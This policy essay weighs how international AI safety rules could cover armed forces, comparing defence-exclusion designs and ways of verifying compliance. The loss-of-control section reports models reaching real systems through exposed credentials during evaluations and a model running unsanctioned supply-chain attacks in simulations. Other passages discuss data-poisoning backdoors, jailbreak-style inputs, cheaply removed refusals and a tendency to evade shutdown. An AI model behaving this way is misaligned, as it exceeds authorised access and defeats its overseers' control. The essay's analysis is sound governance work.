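AI can cause harm abroad through accidents, misuse or loss of control. Armed forces have their own reasons to prevent some of these harms. A shared rule adds most where those reasons are weak, or where good intentions are not enough to prevent the harm.

An accident happens when a system fails at its task, for example when a planning tool mistakes a refugee convoy for an armoured column. Commanders want to avoid failures that kill their own soldiers or waste their weapons, although military safety records show that this motive does not always protect people. They have less reason to worry about errors that harm foreigners. Some errors threaten both sides. Khlaaf and colleagues cite simulations in which commercial models often escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. No army wants to start a war by mistake, but during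 a crisis one may adopt a barely tested tool because it thinks its rival has one.

A military's motive to prevent deliberate misuse depends on who is responsible for it. Every armed force wants to stop thieves from taking its tools, but it may fail, as the United States did when hackers leaked an exploit from its National Security Agency in 2017. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack used that exploit to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. A stolen AI model could spread in the same way.

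When a state uses AI to attack a foreign network, it intends the harm, so a safety standard will not prevent it. The laws of war restrict some of these attacks, and states could agree on further limits, but that would be arms control rather than safety harmonisation. It is a mistake to count such attacks among the hazards that civil harmonisation misses, because most of them would remain lawful even if the safety rules covered armed forces.

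Most of the AI misuse now visible does not depend on military models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", and said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Civil rules could cover much of this supply. Secret state operations are harder to count, so the visible cases probably understate the military share.

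Loss of control means that a model does something its operators did not want and cannot easily stop. This is the hazard most likely to cross borders by itself, because computer networks cross them. During the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. In September the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services the victim trusts) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute has also published a report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during one of the institute's own routine cyber tests.

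Armed forces have an even stronger motive than companies to keep control, since a weapon that ignores orders is worse than useless. But the companies also wanted to contain their models, and they still had incidents because they did not fully understand what the models would do. A military that removes safeguards and trains a model to attack would face behaviour that outside researchers had never studied, and secrecy would keep it from exchanging findings with them. Running the model on an isolated network would offset some of this danger, because a model with no internet connection has fewer ways to escape.

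The premise about hazards is therefore strongest for loss of control. An armed force's interests are also closest to its neighbours' interests on this hazard, so governments might accept some shared duties here that they would refuse for other hazards.

### Civil rules that reach military buyers

One reply is that civil rules affect armed forces even when the law exempts them. Cheverton (2025) makes this case in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Cheverton spent fifteen years at Britain's defence ministry. PrimerAI, which sells AI to defence customers, sponsored the paper.

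Cheverton argues that the boundaries of carve-outs are "porous" when a technology is dual-use, and describes three ways civil rules still affect defence. The rules can change which products and skilled workers are available on the market. Courts can interpret civil law in ways that limit defence users or make them liable, for instance in domestic counter-terrorism. Someone in the supply chain also has to pay for compliance, even if the final customer is exempt. Rules for general-purpose models matter most, because companies build specialised defence products on top of them.

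The paper presents this mainly as a danger to defence. It warns armed forces that they "cannot afford to think [themselves] special" and urges them to take part in debates about civil regulation. The same mechanism is encouraging for anyone who wants safer AI, because an army that buys a commercial model benefits from the civil tests. Cheverton welcomes some of this convergence. The paper recommends that defence standards follow civil ones as far as possible, and that armed forces adopt civil risk-assessment tools, particularly where military and civil AI may share airspace.

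This reply is strong, but it is based on a comparison of laws and policies, and Cheverton does not document a case in which a civil AI rule made a military system safer. The mechanism also weakens as a ministry modifies its copy. And if defence ministries follow the advice to join the civil debate, they may persuade lawmakers to relax the rules for everyone. Critics fear the same will happen with bans on persistent chemicals.

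### Civil weaknesses in military systems

Khlaaf and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, take nearly the opposite view of commercial models. They worry about the risks that come with buying them, whereas Cheverton worries that civil regulation will limit what armed forces can buy.

The argument starts with how companies make AI models. Developers train them on enormous quantities of text and images from the web, where an adversary can plant material in advance. This "poisoned" data might make a model misbehave only when given a particular phrase or picture. Developers then pay many people to label data and score the model's answers, and any of them could do similar damage, deliberately or not. Attackers can also craft inputs that get past a finished model's restrictions, and an attack that works on one model often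 works on others.

Armed forces normally require traceability for critical systems, meaning a record of where every component came from and who worked on it. Commercial models lack such a record. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and were "not recommended for operational use cases". They propose that governments assess whether to build military models without any commercial foundation.

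They also argue for separation because commercial models contain a great deal of personal data, which can help an army, or its enemy, find and target people. Attackers can sometimes extract this data just by observing a model's answers, so keeping the weights secret does not fully protect it. This hazard begins in the civil sector, and a rule about civil training data would address it better than a rule about weapons.

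The paper dates from 2024, and its doubts about what the models can do are now outdated. Traceability remains a problem, because a more capable model can still contain a hidden flaw from its training data. This weakens Cheverton's reply. A civil standard may be good enough for a chatbot, or even a hospital, but not for a system that selects targets.

But separation would have a drawback that matters for harmonisation, because an army with its own model would lose the benefit of civil testing and of the many outside users who find faults in commercial products every day. Khlaaf and colleagues concede that purely military models would still be inaccurate and open to data extraction. Such models would be easier to distinguish from civil ones, which might help arms control in the long run, but in the meantime no outsider would be checking them.

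### Civil rules alone or no agreement

Another reply is that although civil-only rules leave a serious gap, demanding more could prevent any agreement. Vaynman and Volpe's theory supports this view, since they expect states to refuse to disclose their AI algorithms for fear of exposing other weapons and products. The shrinking support for declarations on military AI is also evidence for this view.

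Countries may reduce risk more by seeking rules that exclude defence, if those rules are sufficiently more likely to be agreed. As a rough calculation, let *q* be the chance that countries agree on civil rules alone, *p* the smaller chance that they agree on rules that also cover their armed forces, and *c* the share of cross-border risk that comes from civil AI. Assume that either set of rules removes the same fraction of the risk it covers. Countries then do better to seek civil rules alone whenever *q* × *c* is greater than *p*. If *q* is 60% and *p* is 10%, this is true as long as civil AI accounts for more than a sixth of the cross-border risk.

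Civil rules may also make military AI safer, as Cheverton's argument implies. Let *s* be the strength of this effect, where 0 means no effect and 1 means an effect as strong as that on civil AI. The condition becomes *q* × (*c* + *s* × (1 − *c*)) > *p*. If the chances of agreement are the same as before and *s* is one half, civil rules alone would be the better choice even if all the risk came from military AI.

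These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show that two people can agree about how dangerous military AI is and still disagree about the exclusion. Someone who thinks armed forces will buy ordinary commercial models should worry fairly little about a civil-only agreement, while someone who expects them to build or heavily modify their own should be concerned unless a wider agreement is very unlikely.

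The calculation also leaves out some effects of the exclusion. It may let companies avoid the civil rules, which would make those rules less effective than assumed. A civil agreement could build the trust and technical knowledge needed for a later military one, or it could remove the pressure to negotiate one.

Rules can also cover military activity in part, as with the duty to warn other countries about accidents at military reactors. For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting capabilities, because others can observe what a state does without inspecting its software. They admit that nobody could then respond until the damage is done. That could be too late if people lose control of an AI system.

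### The premise that carries the conclusion

The conclusion depends mainly on the premise that civil and military copies are the same model. If military AI were as distinct from civil AI as a fighter jet is from an airliner, the other premises would still imply a gap in the rules, possibly a dangerous one. But the civil rules would still work for civil AI, as civil aviation rules have for civil aircraft since 1944.

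The argument that a defence exclusion would defeat harmonisation is strong if the rules mainly bind users, and fairly weak if they bind developers before a model leaves the company. Suppose an army and a hospital use identical copies of a model. Under rules for users, the exclusion removes most of the protection from the army's copy, which may be doing the most dangerous work. Under rules for developers, both copies have passed the same tests, provided that defence sales do not release the developer from its duties.

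The argument is strong again for a model that no civilian ever buys. A government could train one itself or commission it in secret. The premise about identical copies would then be false, but harmonised rules for the civil market would still miss the system. For now this is probably a small part of the problem, because the strongest known models come from companies with millions of civilian customers. That part would grow if governments followed Khlaaf and colleagues' advice to consider separate military models, or if developers responded to the Anthropic ruling by building versions that only the armed forces can use.

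## Ways to write a narrower defence exclusion for AI

One detailed proposal for AI comes close to exempting armed forces from safety rules entirely, and another comes close to binding them as tightly as companies. Several designs between these two would protect outsiders while letting armed forces keep most of their secrets.

### Civil AI only, or every programme

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies or models. A country would earn its certificate by regulating civil AI to an agreed minimum standard. Other members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling those countries AI chips. Because national regulators would deal with the companies, governments should be less afraid that foreigners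 will learn their laboratories' secrets.

Trager and colleagues start with civil AI even though they expect armed forces to compete more fiercely than companies, and think that countries behind in the race may have the strongest incentive to cut corners. One reason is that companies were building most of the leading models. In 2022, American companies invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. They also argue that every leading AI country was already discussing domestic rules, and that arms control is slow and often fails. They want governments to pursue limits on military AI at the same time, and think that civil rules could become "a de facto standard" for military systems.

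Their definition of civil AI includes everything except AI "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A commercial model would therefore remain civil after an army bought it. But elsewhere they distinguish civil from military AI by how people use it, which would put the army's copy outside the rules. A treaty would have to choose one definition, and the first would exclude much less AI.

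At the other extreme, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some 2025 models exceeded, and requires approval for runs above 10²².

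These limits bind each government as well as everyone in its jurisdiction, so they cover armed forces. The draft allows exemptions for kinds of work that a technical body considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but not for kinds of user. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that superintelligence created anywhere would threaten the security of every country. On that view, a military project would be as dangerous as a commercial one.

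The draft treaty is less strict about military sites than this reasoning implies. Inspectors could have less physical access to sensitive data centres and rely more on automated checks. Any party could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. Inspectors would then get access within 24 hours. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own bases. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither country is worried enough to sign.

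Newer proposals also lean towards checking everyone. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and then pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited data centres. Such a pause could hardly work if military data centres were exempt, because a secret programme could move into one. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more cautious. It suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control, and discusses confidence-building measures, smaller steps that make military research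 more transparent.

### Duties before there is a customer

Lawmakers could attach safety duties to training, before the model has a customer and before anyone needs to decide whether it is military. Anyone planning a training run above a set size would have to report it beforehand, test the finished model and protect its weights. A later defence contract would not release them from these duties. EU and Californian rules for developers already work partly like this.

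*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a practical reason to act this early. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, so there are far fewer places to watch during training. Once the model exists, no government could prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

A government that trains its own model is the hard case, because there is no supplier to regulate. The treaty could apply the duty to public bodies too, as the MIRI draft does. A defence ministry would accept this more readily if it reported to security-cleared officials in its own country, but foreign governments would then have to trust those officials.

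Changes made after delivery are another gap. The MIRI draft limits further training of older models to 10²³ operations. The EU's threshold for modified models is about a third of the original computing power. For a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, changes more than 300 times as large as the draft allows would fall below that threshold. Some dangerous changes would fall within even the draft's limit, because removing a model's refusals takes relatively little computing power. Duties that apply at training therefore work best for armed forces that use commercial models with little modification.

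### Due regard with defined content

Each government decides for itself what aviation's duty of due regard requires. An AI version could specify what armed forces must do whenever they use a system where it might harm outsiders, such as on the public internet or in airspace shared with airliners. They might have to test the system for loss of control, keep a working way to shut it down, and record what it does so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. They might also have to warn the developer about faults that endanger civil users of the same model.

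Armed forces would probably object most to the duty to warn, because intelligence agencies may want to exploit flaws rather than disclose them. The treaty could limit the duty to flaws that might make a model act dangerously without an attacker, such as a tendency to evade shutdown. Agencies have little use for such flaws, which endanger their own side as much as anyone else.

Compliance would also be hard to verify. An annual statement to a domestic auditor, signed by a named official, would help somewhat, because that official would be answerable if it were false. The statement would not satisfy a rival government, but this duty mainly protects civilians who share networks and airspace with the armed forces, many of whom are in the same country.

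### A military standard with its own regulator

Armed forces could instead write their own AI safety code and prove that it protects people as well as the civil code does. The regulator enforcing it would need security clearance, its own budget, the power to stop a system's use, and independence from the commanders who want the system. European military airworthiness rules are a precedent for the code, and Britain's Military Aviation Authority is one for the regulator.

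Staffing a military regulator might be harder for AI than for aircraft. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff in total. The regulator would have to recruit from roughly the same group, and its recruits would need security clearance and have to accept a government salary. It could borrow specialists from a civil AI institute, which would also help keep the military and civil standards aligned.

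Foreign governments have a more basic objection, which is that they cannot see whether a secret regulator does its job. Trager and colleagues' idea of certifying countries suggests a partial answer. Foreign assessors could examine the regulator's legal powers, budget, staffing and independence without seeing any military model, much as ICAO already audits how well states supervise their civil airlines. A well-designed regulator can still approve an unsafe system, so assessors could also watch it test a civil model, which would show how competent it was without revealing anything secret.

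### Exemptions listed in advance

A treaty could cover military AI in general and list the exemptions. Governments would negotiate the list before the rules took effect, much as they negotiate exemptions from bans on persistent chemicals.

A defence exclusion could list the duties from which armed forces are exempt, rather than the exempt uses. For example, armed forces might not have to publish test results but would still have to run the tests. This would avoid two problems with listing uses. Such a list would suit general-purpose models badly, since officers can put the same model to a new use every week, and it might also reveal an army's plans to rivals.

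The list would need a way to change quickly. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body may alter some limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Similarly, a government at war could claim a new military exemption at once, then lose it after a month unless other members agreed. The main military powers would probably insist on a veto over that decision, which would weaken the check considerably.

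### Exceptions that governments must justify and renew

A more flexible treaty would let each government make its own exceptions, as long as it gave written reasons, reported how many it had made and renewed them regularly. Some European governments already put time limits on their defence exemptions from chemicals rules and publish how many they have granted.

Nobody could produce such a count for AI today. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves defence out of its survey because similar carve-outs recur across the sample and the rules that replace the civil ones are often unpublished. A missing document could mean that a rule is secret or that none exists, so only a legal duty to report would make the count reliable.

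The treaty could also require governments to report how much computing power their exceptions cover. That would be harder to disguise than the number of exceptions, since one broad exception could replace many narrow ones. Armed forces might fear that an exact figure would expose the size of their programmes, but a broad range published once a year would reveal much less.

Requiring renewal makes someone reconsider an exception, though they may approve it out of habit. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses a similar rule for a whole agreement, which would lapse on a fixed date unless its members voted to extend it. Such a date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the agreement to lapse can prepare to expand as soon as it does. Military exceptions carry the opposite danger, because a ministry that expects renewal has little reason to prepare to comply.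 Requiring the ministry to submit a compliance plan at each renewal would at least make it explain the delay.

Finke also considers letting a state leave the agreement in extraordinary circumstances, and recommends four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken so far. A state that gives notice loses the benefits of membership and warns its rivals. An exception for one programme has much smaller drawbacks for the state, so governments would probably prefer exceptions if the agreement offered both.

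### Accident notices that include military systems

The duty to warn other countries about accidents at military reactors could have an AI equivalent. A government would have to notify other countries if people abroad might be at risk because a model had escaped its control or someone had stolen a dangerous one. The government would tell them what the model could do and how to recognise and stop it, but not why the armed forces had it.

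Governments might stay silent about an escaped military model to avoid embarrassment or hide a weakness. But they would also have a strong reason to give a prompt warning, because the victims might otherwise think they were under attack and retaliate. This makes the duty to warn more attractive to armed forces than most safety rules, particularly in a crisis.

The government responsible would still judge whether an incident was serious enough, so other countries should have a right to ask about it. The MIRI draft gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another government's concern and five days to explain. That is faster than the ten days the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but software can spread around the world in much less time. For an escaped model, the first notice would need to arrive within hours, even if it contained little detail.

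### What rivals could check

Most of these designs can do some good without international inspection, because national auditors and courts can enforce them. A pause or a limit on training would need inspection, because each country will want proof that its rivals are not cheating.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into monitoring known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden hardware. They compare eight proposals and conclude that finding hidden hardware will be the first task to fail as dangerous models need less computing power. Tracking new chips is much easier, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, using machines made by one Dutch company, ASML. Their analysis covers technical feasibility but not whether governments would agree.

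Several checks would reveal little about how armed forces use AI. The table sets out how mature each one is.

| What a rival could check | Method | What it reveals about classified use | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a large data centre exists | Satellite images and power use | Almost nothing | Reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 powerful chips |
| Where new chips go | Tracking from the factory to the data centre | How many chips the armed forces have | Technically feasible, but needs an agreement |
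| Whether chips are switched off | Inspectors on site | Almost nothing | Possible now |
| Whether chips could train a large model together | Limits on the connections between them | Little | Possible for known sites, but new training methods could defeat it |
| What a training run contained | Reviewing code and repeating parts of the run | A great deal | Early, and hard to do without exposing secrets |
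| Whether small hidden sites exist | Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers | Varies | Unreliable |

Limiting the speed of links between chips is the most promising check for military sites. With 2025 methods, training a model required much faster links than running one. Inspectors who confirmed that a site had only slow links could therefore be fairly sure that nobody was training a frontier model there, without learning what the existing models were doing. Barnett warns that better methods for training across separate small sites would weaken such checks.

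More sophisticated equipment will take longer to develop. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it would take another two to five years to develop monitoring features built into chips that were secure enough to deter a capable government from tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record a data centre's network traffic so that rivals could later check the owner's declarations. The device is still a schematic design, and it could not find an undeclared data centre.

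The known gaps in tracking AI chips are large. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Intelligence agencies could certainly find more, since Epoch looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips or more have no known owner. The MIRI draft would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 powerful chips, and 16 such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

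Military secrecy makes these gaps harder to close. Barnett points out that an honest government has the same difficulty as a cheating one in persuading rivals that its closed bases contain no forbidden programme. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a related problem, in which researchers could develop a better training method at a small secret site and then use it at a large monitored one. Inspectors reviewing the code at the monitored site might notice the new method, but they would not detect a project that stayed entirely hidden.

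Gan's model shows why delay matters. Two countries pause, one of them six months behind the other, but both keep adding computing power. The longer the pause lasts, the faster the country behind could catch up by cheating, and the less time the leader would have to respond. In Gan's example, this time falls from 12 months to 5.74 over two years. As it shrinks, each country needs better monitoring to deter the other. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs more than at least one of them gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to 31.8 months, and doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start.

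The inputs are illustrative, so the exact dates mean little. But the model probably understates the military difficulty, because it includes only the resources spent on monitoring, not the harm a country may suffer by letting a rival look inside.

Rival states have accepted intrusive inspections before. The United States and the Soviet Union's successor states carried out hundreds in the first few years of START I, the 1991 treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals. Its last successor, New START, expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Uppsala University (2026) argues that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel highly vulnerable, and that those conditions no longer exist. Governments would still have to want an AI agreement, even if better equipment made it less burdensome.

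### Coverage and acceptability

The table compares the designs by how much of the hazard they would cover and how likely military powers are to accept them. "Evidence" means a similar rule has a record in another field or in current AI law. "Conjecture" means the judgement rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

| Design | Hazard covered | Acceptance by military powers |
|---|---|---|
| Civil-only certification | Much of the risk from commercial models, little from purely military ones (conjecture) | High for the military exclusion (evidence); uncertain for the trade penalties (conjecture) |
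| Duties at training | Faults present before delivery, but few introduced later (conjecture) | Fairly high for companies (evidence); low for governments' own models (conjecture) |
| Defined due regard | Accidents and loss of control that affect civilians (conjecture) | High for a vague duty (evidence); moderate for a precise one (conjecture) |
| Military standard and regulator | Potentially most accidents and loss of control (mixed evidence) | Moderate, and higher after a serious accident (evidence) |
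| Exemptions listed in advance | Everything not on the list (conjecture) | Low to moderate (some evidence from chemicals) |
| Justified and renewed exceptions | Everything outside the exceptions, which may grow (evidence) | Moderate, if each government decides for itself (evidence) |
| Accident notices | Limits the damage but prevents few accidents (evidence) | Fairly high (evidence from nuclear accidents) |
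| Treaty binding all programmes | The most, if hidden sites can be found (conjecture) | Very low at present (evidence) |

The judgements about acceptance are firmer because governments have shown repeatedly what they will sign. They usually accept duties to warn or consider outsiders more easily than inspection, and would rather decide on their own exceptions than ask a rival. Recent diplomacy on military AI fits this pattern. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026, which do not commit any government to a rule.

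Governments may not act as they have in the past if they come to see AI as an immediate danger to themselves. Finke assumes that countries negotiating a limit would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they would then care less about sovereignty and easy verification. The broader designs become more realistic if that assumption holds. Otherwise, the easiest places to start are accident notices and duties that apply during training, since neither requires armed forces to show a rival how they use their models.

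The judgements about coverage are much weaker, because nobody outside the governments concerned knows how much military AI there is, how far armed forces modify commercial models, or how often those systems fail.
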